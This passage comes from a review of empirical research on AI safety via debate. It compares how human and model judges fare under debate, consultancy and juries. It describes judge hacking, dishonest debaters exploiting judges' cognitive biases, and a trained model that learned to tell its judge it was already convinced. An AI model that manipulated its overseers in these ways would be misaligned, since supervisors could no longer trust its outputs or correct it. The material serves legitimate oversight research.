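Khan and colleagues also ran a test missing from the 2023 work, in which the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, saw the debaters' quotations without their arguments. It judged best with quotations alone, less well with quotations and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. Free argument gave the dishonest side more ways to mislead. Human judges seem to have worked similarly, since 81% of those who filled in a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. This fits the 2022 experiments, in which quotations helped and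 arguments did not. These results suggest that much of debate's benefit in this setting comes from having two opponents search the story for evidence.

### What happened as debaters grew more persuasive

Irving and colleagues had hoped that in debate it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, two debaters who both become better at winning should make the judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues tested this with 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of sampling. Some debaters also revised their drafts after another model had criticised them. GPT-4-Turbo judged a tournament, and the results gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. A debater with rating *E*<sub>1</sub> should beat one with rating *E*<sub>2</sub> with probability

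*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>2</sub> − *E*<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>).

Claude 2.1 without extra sampling had a rating of zero by definition. GPT-4-Turbo choosing among 16 versions had a rating of 141, so it should win about 69% of debates between the two.

Each debater argued for both correct and wrong answers, and Khan and colleagues calculated a separate rating for each role. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the better debaters. In another test, on new questions, each debater argued against a copy of itself, and the judge was right more often when the debater had a higher rating.

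With consultants, by contrast, as the consultant chose among more versions of its argument, its false arguments improved more than its true ones and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made these models good at arguing for the truth and poor at arguing against it, so the false arguments had more room to improve.

The rating depends only on who wins, so a developer could raise it even on questions nobody knows the answer to. The result therefore matters for the original proposal, in which models learn to debate by trying to win. However, some of the advantage of truth may come from a reluctance to lie that the debaters acquired in training. Models defending a wrong answer often conceded, and Khan and colleagues had to adjust the prompts and choose tempting wrong answers to reduce this. But reluctance cannot easily explain the whole pattern, because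 sampling helped dishonest consultants most, while in debates the honest side's advantage grew.

The evidence that this trend holds for human judges is weaker. Khan and colleagues had people judge two lower-rated debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and accuracy was lower than in any batch of debates between GPT-4 models. But accuracy in the GPT-4 batches was always between 86% and 92%, even in the first batch, where the debaters used no extra sampling. Extra sampling therefore made no obvious difference to human judges, though the questions differed between batches, which could hide a small effect. The two weaker debaters also produced similar accuracy, although their ratings were 139 points apart. Model judges and people are evidently persuaded by slightly different things, and a stronger model may help human judges mainly because it understands the story better.

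The mistakes support this last explanation. Human judges chose wrongly in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, and Khan and colleagues read every session in which they did. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often overlooking a passage that would have settled the question. In 26% it had not properly answered its opponent, and in 25% the judge had misread the debate or missed important evidence. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Human debaters in 2023 had caused the same kinds of mistakes.

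### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have opinions, unlike an obscure science-fiction story. They screened 650 people and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that scientific articles support or contradict, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, with access to relevant sources that it could cite.

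Judges said whether a claim was true, took part in a three-round debate or consultancy in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after, based on 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

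Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 15.2 points for mainstream judges is the gap between their final scores after debate and after consultancy, and about half of it comes from consultancy making them less accurate. Among sceptical judges, the gap is 4.7 points, which is not statistically significant.

Consultancy caused most of its harm when a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the opposite. In 140 such sessions, judges gave up the correct answer about half the time, and mainstream judges did so 60% of the time. In a debate, these judges also heard someone defend what they already believed. Mainstream judges moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

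Debate also improved the judges' confidence ratings, but the ratings were still only slightly more useful than none at all. Rahman and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so their confidence after a consultancy was misleading.

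The experiment is a weaker test of whether debate can overcome a false belief than it looks. Sceptical judges were initially only two points less accurate than mainstream ones, so a person's general view of the pandemic barely predicted whether they would be right about a particular claim. The results show that debate helps people who care about a subject, but few of the judges had to abandon a position to answer correctly.

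GPT-4o also judged the debates and was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people. When Rahman and colleagues told it to answer as someone with a participant's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona. They see this as a promising way to supervise models. However, its verdicts on debates matched the participants' slightly less often with a persona (66.1%) than without one (67.9%).

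### Judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues designed their experiment around judges' false beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and wrote a true and a false general view of each. They then wrote ten pairs of more specific statements on each subject. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to believe the false statement that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, rather than the true statement that it restricted an existing market. About half the judges held the false general view.

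Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. They had no hidden text, so their only advantage over the judges was knowing more. Each of the 507 participants judged a single session, so no one could learn from earlier sessions how the debaters behaved. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each stage.

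| Session | Before | After the arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | – |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6 | 58.4 | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

The gain of 16 points in the basic debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), and consultancy made no significant difference. However, the debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by less than nine points, which could easily happen by chance with groups of this size. Two other groups answered the same question before and after a debate. On a simple average of the three debate groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 58%. A gain of about ten points is probably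 a better estimate of debate's effect here, and it is close to the seven points that Rahman and colleagues found.

It is less clear whether the judges learned anything about the subject as a whole. When the second question was about a different statement, 58.4% answered correctly, about the same share as in the basic debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction carries over, but the result is not significantly better than chance, with a plausible range of 49% to 67%.

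Confident verdicts were again more reliable. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts from judges who were at least 75% confident, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. Raising the threshold to 85% added only one point and left just 28% of the verdicts. An overseer who acted only on very confident verdicts would still be wrong a quarter of the time, much more often than with the hidden stories. Verified quotations may explain the difference, because Khan and colleagues' judges could rely on them, whereas Carro and colleagues' judges had to decide which model to believe. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them, so a few of the supposed mistakes may not be mistakes.

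### Model judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models, with much less consistent results.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | < 0.01 |

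GPT-5.2 improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost six points, though that drop was just short of statistical significance. Consultancy, which uses a single adviser, also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell to about the level of guessing.

These judges differed from the human ones mainly in what they already knew. Most of them could answer more than 80% of the questions alone, so they had little to learn from a debate and many correct answers they could be talked out of. The model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment could not have known the plot of a hidden story, so they started at chance, and they gained 28 points. Carro and colleagues give this explanation too, and add that the stronger judges were close to the debaters in ability. Their result is therefore weak evidence about judges much less capable than the debaters, except perhaps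 where the judges were small open models.

To make the comparison with people fairer, they instructed models to hold either the true or the false general view, which lowered starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. When Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned the false view, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. But they had instructed the model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. A judge that kept its false view may have been following the first instruction, so it is a poor stand-in for a person with a mistaken belief.

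### Juries

Asking several judges can reduce the effect of individual mistakes. If each judge has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority verdict of three judges is wrong 22% of the time, and that of seven is wrong 13% of the time. In Khan and colleagues' debates, combining the verdicts of up to six people, giving more weight to confident verdicts, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

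Adding judges makes a majority vote less accurate when a question plays on a bias that misleads most of them. If the bias misleads each judge 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. Debaters trying to win have a reason to look for such questions. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that both the institute's plan for a safety argument based on debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, include biased judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

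Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) proposed juries as a defence against judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors. In Carro and colleagues' summary of the theoretical argument, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury could reduce the risk because its members would not all share the same weakness. Voudouris and colleagues left open how much diversity a jury needs, whether jurors should talk to each other, how to use jurors' confidence, and whether to mix people with models.

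Carro and colleagues formed panels by grouping the human verdicts they had already collected and counting votes. Majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When confident judges had more weight, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% afterwards, the highest figure for human judges in the experiment. Most of that improvement came from the debate. The individual judges in these groups were right about 61% of the time after reading it, so weighted voting added about four points. Discussion did not reliably improve accuracy, whether people talked among themselves for a few minutes or exchanged short messages with two models.

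The mix of models on a panel of model judges mattered more than the number of judges. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a difference that may have been due to chance. When the seven judges came from several models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

The reason seems to be conformity. In panels of identical copies, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and adopted one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Forcing three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. But the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

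This supports the case for diversity, but the experiment did not test the danger that worried Voudouris, Witte and Akata. The researchers assigned the statements that the debaters argued for, so no debater could search for a claim that a whole jury would misjudge.

### Rhetoric aimed at the judge's biases

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models deliberately exploit such weaknesses. The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Each model described the case, made its accusation, and then answered its opponent. Neither could invent facts, and the judge had not read the story.

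Liu and colleagues wrote one ordinary debate and 16 altered versions for each story, 68 debates in total. In an altered version, one side's argument and reply used a style designed to exploit one of four known biases: people give too much weight to what they hear first, prefer longer answers, trust technical language and overlook faulty reasoning. For each bias, the side accusing the culprit used the style in half of the altered debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in the other half. This let them separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

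Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for naming the culprit. The altered style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. If half the judges would accuse a suspect after an ordinary debate, about 59% would do so when the accuser used the style and about 41% when the opponent used it.

Each of the four biases on its own produced an estimate between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that these styles as a group influence people, but not which of them do. Liu and colleagues had six language models judge every altered debate beforehand, and kept a version only if it moved at least one model in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They rewrote the other versions until those passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect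 of rhetoric that was selected for its influence. That is relevant to models that learn by trial and error what wins, but it overstates the influence of a style chosen without such testing.

The effect was probably also larger because Liu and colleagues altered one side but kept the opponent's words from the ordinary debate. The opponent was replying to a different argument, so it never pointed out a fallacy or asked for plain language. The judges therefore lacked the protection that debate is supposed to offer.

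Such a reply might have helped, since only 30% of the judges could say which side had used a biased style. Those who could were less likely to have chosen that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others). But the judges answered this question after giving their verdicts, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have already rejected.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the two stories where it spoke second may have been harder. Together, the figures imply that judges named the culprit only about half the time, no better than guessing between two suspects.

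### Net gain and susceptibility

The two experiments from October 2026 measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Carro and colleagues asked the same people for a verdict before and after a debate in which neither side had special instructions to exploit biases, and found that people moved towards the truth. That result is the net effect of all the arguments in the debate, both good and misleading. Liu and colleagues measured how much a verdict changes when one side gains a rhetorical advantage, and found that verdicts shifted towards the side with the more manipulative style. They did not ask for a verdict before the debate, so they cannot say whether it left judges better or worse informed.

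Both findings can be true of the same judges. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 41% to 58%, as in Carro and colleagues' main comparison, and a manipulative style shifts accuracy by 8.6 points in favor of the side that uses it. If honest and dishonest debaters are equally likely to use it, the effects cancel and average accuracy stays at 58%. If only dishonest debaters use it, accuracy falls to about 49%, which erases about half of the gain. The two tasks were too different for these numbers to be a forecast, but they show that the outcome depends on which side uses the style more.

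Dishonest debaters will probably use rhetoric more, because honest ones can often win with evidence. Training may also teach models unintended tricks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model without an opponent learned to write that the judge was already convinced. However, when Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive arguments for both sides, which should favour any rhetoric that works, their model judge became more accurate. They also gave the judge verified quotations and limited the length of every argument, after noticing that model judges preferred longer arguments even when these were worse. The limit removes the advantage of length, one of the four advantages that Liu and colleagues tested.

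Neither 2026 experiment shows whether having an opponent reduces how much rhetoric sways people. Liu and colleagues had no consultancy condition, so a single adviser using the same styles might have moved people by much more than 8.6 points. This is plausible because in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a lone consultant arguing for a falsehood talked people out of a correct answer about half the time. A direct test would compare the same rhetoric in a consultancy, in a debate where the opponent's arguments are fixed, and in a debate where the opponent can respond to the rhetoric.

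## Language models as judges

Human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from language models, about 150 times as many as from people. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used only model judges in their 2024 study, which was faster and cheaper and let them make about five million model calls. Model judges also let researchers control the gap in ability between judge and debaters. They can start with a judge somewhat weaker than the debaters, then show the same arguments to a stronger one.

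The results carry over to people only if weak models misjudge strong ones in roughly the way people would misjudge an AI system that surpasses them. There are reasons to doubt this. A judge and debaters with similar training may share blind spots, and a person facing a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training prepares models to answer questions directly rather than to judge debates. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped the human judges but not most of the model judges. However, developers may well use an older model to supervise its successor's training, in which case the weak model is the real judge rather than a stand-in for a person.

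### Nine tasks and four judges

Most earlier debates between models were about stories hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues also wanted to test gaps in skill, so they took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and gave every question one right and one wrong answer.

| Judge's disadvantage | Task | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the text | QuALITY | Long stories |
| | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles |
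| | GPQA with explanations | Very hard science questions; debaters see an expert's explanation |
| Weaker model, same information | GPQA | The same questions without the explanation |
| | MMLU | School and college subjects |
| | GSM8K | Two programs for a school maths problem, one of which gives the right result |
| | PrOntoQA | Two chains of logical reasoning, one with its statements negated |
| | TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods |
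| Same information, with images | MMMU | College-level questions that include pictures |

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, all much weaker than the models of 2026. A debate had three rounds with up to 150 words per turn, and each debater submitted the most persuasive of four drafts. Each question also had two consultancies, one arguing for the right answer and one for the wrong answer.

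Debate beat this kind of consultancy on every type of task. The comparison with direct question answering was much less favourable.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
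| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the questions with pictures, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11). When Kenton and colleagues gave the judges the hidden articles, all four, including the weaker models, did better than they had with debates between two strong models.

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the debates, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, whose arguments gave it little new information. So the informative judges when no text was hidden are GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. One of them improved slightly, but a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence among several comparisons.

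Changing the format hardly affected the judge's accuracy. One round worked as well as three, and choosing among four drafts did not make the judge noticeably more accurate. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict made no difference or made it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning may have led it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on questions about hidden texts, as Khan and colleagues had found, but the effect was smaller, and it was hard to see on the other questions.

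Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates without hidden text in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. This is a problem for the idea that a lie is easy to refute. The other 12 debates were on TruthfulQA, where six of the mistakes came from ambiguous questions.

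### Letting the adviser choose

Consultancy with assigned answers is a weak baseline if the judge tends to accept the adviser's answer. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that an earlier model judge had accepted the lone adviser's answer about 90% of the time, which would put its accuracy close to chance.

Kenton and colleagues therefore added two variants. In open consultancy, which the researcher Fabien Roger had proposed earlier in 2024, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it chose and its opponent has to defend the other. Kenton and colleagues reused existing sessions for this, selecting those in which a model had happened to argue for the answer it gave when asked directly. The model's direct answer was right on 88% of the questions with hidden text, 84% of those without, and 71% of those with pictures.

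In open consultancy, judges were about as willing to accept the adviser's mistakes as its correct answers. In open debate, they rejected many more of the mistakes but also a few more of the correct answers. The two effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge on questions without hidden text, while weaker judges were less accurate in open debate. With hidden text, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy.

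Two equally accurate judges can still differ in a way that matters for training. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. A judge who accepts every answer is correct 84 times and rewards 16 wrong answers. A judge who accepts 76 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones is also correct 84 times, but rewards half as many wrong answers. Training on the first judge's verdicts would not discourage any of the model's errors.

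Judges also found an adviser's own mistakes harder to catch than wrong answers it had been told to defend. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a model that chooses its own answer is wrong mainly on difficult questions, whereas random assignment also gives it wrong answers to defend on easy ones. Experiments with assigned answers may therefore make oversight look easier than it would be in practice.

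### Measuring the advantage of honesty

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In their trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer to school maths problems more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would score higher on accuracy than most methods that rely on a weak judge, although it involves no oversight.

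Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

*ASD* = log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>

Here *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability the judge gives the correct answer when the model argues for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability the judge gives the wrong answer when the model argues for that one. They come from separate sessions and need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero and a model gains nothing by being honest.

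This lets researchers compare debate with consultancy without deciding how often the adviser should be wrong. Sudhir and colleagues did so on 100 school maths problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and some of the models arguing to it had a calculator, which it lacked. Debate gave honesty the largest advantage. Consultancy gave the smallest, below even the result when the judge answered alone. It also did worse than a version in which the judge read a single argument and could not ask questions, so talking to the adviser seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

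The experiment is small and its questions are easy. Another weakness, shared by most work on debate, is that the "dishonest" model is an ordinary one instructed to argue for the wrong answer. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how well such a model imitates one that really is trying to deceive.

### A critic that may agree

Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal avoided assigned answers in a different way. In their May 2026 study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes a solution to a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. After two more rounds of argument, a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

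The problems were 976 programming tasks, which hidden tests can check, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the solver has to work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. The judge could see everything except the correct answer.

Most of the proposed solutions were right, so a judge could score well by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they take precision (the share of such verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of such solutions that the judge identifies). They combine the two as

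*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and average the results for the two verdicts. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right. One judge approves all 100. Another approves 70 of the 80 right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Both are accurate 80% of the time. The first has an *F*<sub>1</sub> of 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.44. The second has 0.875 and 0.5, which gives 0.69.

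The table shows how often each model solves the problems alone and how many percentage points debate gained over open consultancy.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | +10.8 |
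| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | +10.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | +0.6 |

The gains on the first three pairings are statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, which judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points less often after a debate. On the last two pairings, Elasky and colleagues can rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points, but not smaller ones. When a second adviser replaced the critic, and both advisers independently solved the same programming problems and defended their answers, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the smaller one got worse.

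Debate's gain over consultancy on the first pairing depends on the judge's instructions. The researchers originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. With simpler instructions, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy but only from 0.83 to 0.85 in debate. This cut the gain to 7.3 points, so about half of the original advantage came from instructions that lowered scores more in consultancy than in debate.

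After the researchers posted a summary of these results, a commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who approve and reject in more even proportions, even if they are guessing. The researchers calculated that on the first pairing, random verdicts in the same proportions would give debate an advantage of only about one point. The commenter also objected that a critic free to agree is just part of a better grading procedure, and that oversight methods need testing against a model that is trying to win. The researchers accepted that their debates were not adversarial and said they wanted to train models on both kinds of debate. Their results show that honest criticism can help a weak judge, but provide little evidence about whether the judge could resist a dishonest critic.

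### Two conditions for a gain

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone. The judge must also check what the critic says, not merely summarise it.

Debate helped Qwen3.5-122B's judge but not gpt-oss-120B's, and the models' general ability does not explain the difference. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B solved 8.5 percentage points more programming problems than its judge, and gpt-oss-120B solved 8.7 points more than its judge. The critics differed in how well they could classify solutions. In the two pairings where debate brought no gain, the critic was about as good at this as the judge.

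The researchers searched the transcripts for signs that judges had checked the arguments, such as working through a solution themselves. Judges in the three successful pairings showed such signs in 78–100% of the correct verdicts reviewed. For gpt-oss, the rate fell from 67–82% in consultancy to 16–31% when a critic was present. For the smallest Qwen judge, it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Both conditions held on three pairings and both failed on two, so it is impossible to tell whether either is enough by itself. The successful judges also ended up almost as accurate as their critics, which could also happen if they just copied the critics. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. They conclude that the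 judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, though critics also tend to be wrong on harder problems. They also warn that a rule based on five pairings is only a hypothesis.

Argument after the critic's opening statement added no measurable benefit. On the successful pairings, a judge who saw only the solution and that statement gave the same verdict as one who read the full debate 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues and Sudhir and colleagues also found no benefit from extra rounds. These results fit poorly with a theory in which each round lets the judge settle harder questions, but Sudhir and colleagues point out that their problems may have been too simple to need more than one round. Extra rounds may still help a very weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a rebuttal helped only when the researchers had stopped the judge from reasoning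 before its verdict.

### Choosing arguments as a substitute for training

All of these experiments test whether debate improves a verdict. The original purpose was to improve the model being judged, which requires training it on the verdicts. Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to see where such training might lead. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) describes the procedure:

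1. A model writes 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. A weaker model reads each combination and gives a probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, the researchers favour the critiques that lower this probability most.
4. They then favour the solutions that do best against those critiques, and check how often these are actually correct.

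The researchers imitate stronger training by picking the best of more samples, which they can do separately for the proposer and the critic. The full set of arguments for one problem takes about 52,500 calls and costs around $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main debater. The study therefore covers only 28 problems, which involve programming, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, and proofs in the formal language Lean.

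Without a critic, selecting the programs that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, a form of judge hacking that occurred without any training. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding one ordinary critique reduced judge hacking on programs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. On programs and puzzles, debate also did better than letting the proposer use the same amount of extra text to reason.

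Choosing the most damaging critiques added no measurable effect beyond that of having a critic. If the same is true in training, a fixed critic could provide much of debate's benefit, and there would be little need for two models to improve by competing. But the team says that its method could not detect small effects, and that stronger critics may matter only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one.

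One published critique shows that a judge may check very little. A program was meant to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. The critique tested it on a centre with two neighbours, where the program gives 6, and claimed that the true answer was 4. The correct answer is 5, because the first step from the centre always reaches one neighbour, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other neighbour takes three more steps on average. The critique was right that the program was wrong, but its own answer was also wrong. The judge gave the program no chance of being correct. It could not work through the example because it had to answer with a single word. In another run, the judge could reason before answering, but this made little difference to the overall results except when there was no critic.

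### Where gains and null results part

Hidden information explains much of the contrast in Kenton and colleagues' study, because the same debaters and judges handled both kinds of question. Jiang, Chen and colleagues argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) that withholding a text is a poor substitute for a gap in ability. Still, debate helped three of the judges in Elasky and colleagues' study when no text was hidden, so a judge can benefit from criticism as well as from evidence.

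The choice of baseline can decide whether there is a gain at all. In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and reported these macro-F1 scores:

| Debater and judge | Debate | Solution with the proposer's defence | Solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

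Debate beats open consultancy in every row, but mostly because the proposer's one-sided defence made all three judges worse. In two of the three rows, a judge who read the solution with no defence did about as well as with debate, or better. Only the larger Qwen judge did better with debate in both comparisons, and its advantage shrinks from 15.5 points over consultancy to 4.9 over reading the solution alone. On the programming problems and puzzles, by contrast, debate also beat reading the solution alone in the three successful pairings, by 15 to 19 points.

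Elasky and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence on the size of the gap by showing the same debates to a stronger judge. When they replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B, which had also written the arguments, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy and stayed at about 0.83 in debate. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find most of the errors without a critic.

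A very large gap in ability between judge and debaters does not help either. As a judge, Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate even when the text was hidden from it. Jiang and colleagues gave weak judges expert-level questions on which two stronger models disagreed and one was right. After a standard debate, the judges' accuracy averaged 49.2%. It rose to 62.1% when the two models could change their answers and tried to resolve the disagreement together. But once the models agree, the judge mostly accepts their answer, so the method relies on both models being honest, which Jiang and colleagues assume.

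Debate therefore seems to help most when the judge cannot find an error alone but can recognise it once someone points it out. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for this before relying on a critic, by measuring whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The first measurement requires known answers, so developers would have to make it on problems they can already check and hope the result holds for problems they cannot.

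## Training language models to debate

Researchers in the experiments above prompted language models to debate but did not train them to. Some, such as Khan and colleagues, also picked the most persuasive of several drafts. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had proposed training the debaters, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. They called alignment "a training-time problem" because a system's incentives are hard to correct once it has learned them.

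A prompted debate shows whether a judge can use the arguments a model writes today, but training changes those arguments. A model rewarded for winning will do more of whatever has won before, whether that is finding real errors or pleasing the judge. Prompted experiments can't show which it will learn. Most also can't show whether its answers would improve, because the experimenters assign them.

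Irving and colleagues also hoped that self-play would find strategies close to an equilibrium and stay there. Otherwise, debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to counter dishonesty, and then lose to a dishonest opponent. They hoped the trained system would be about as capable as one trained without debate, since a safe method has to compete with unsafe ones.

### One training step

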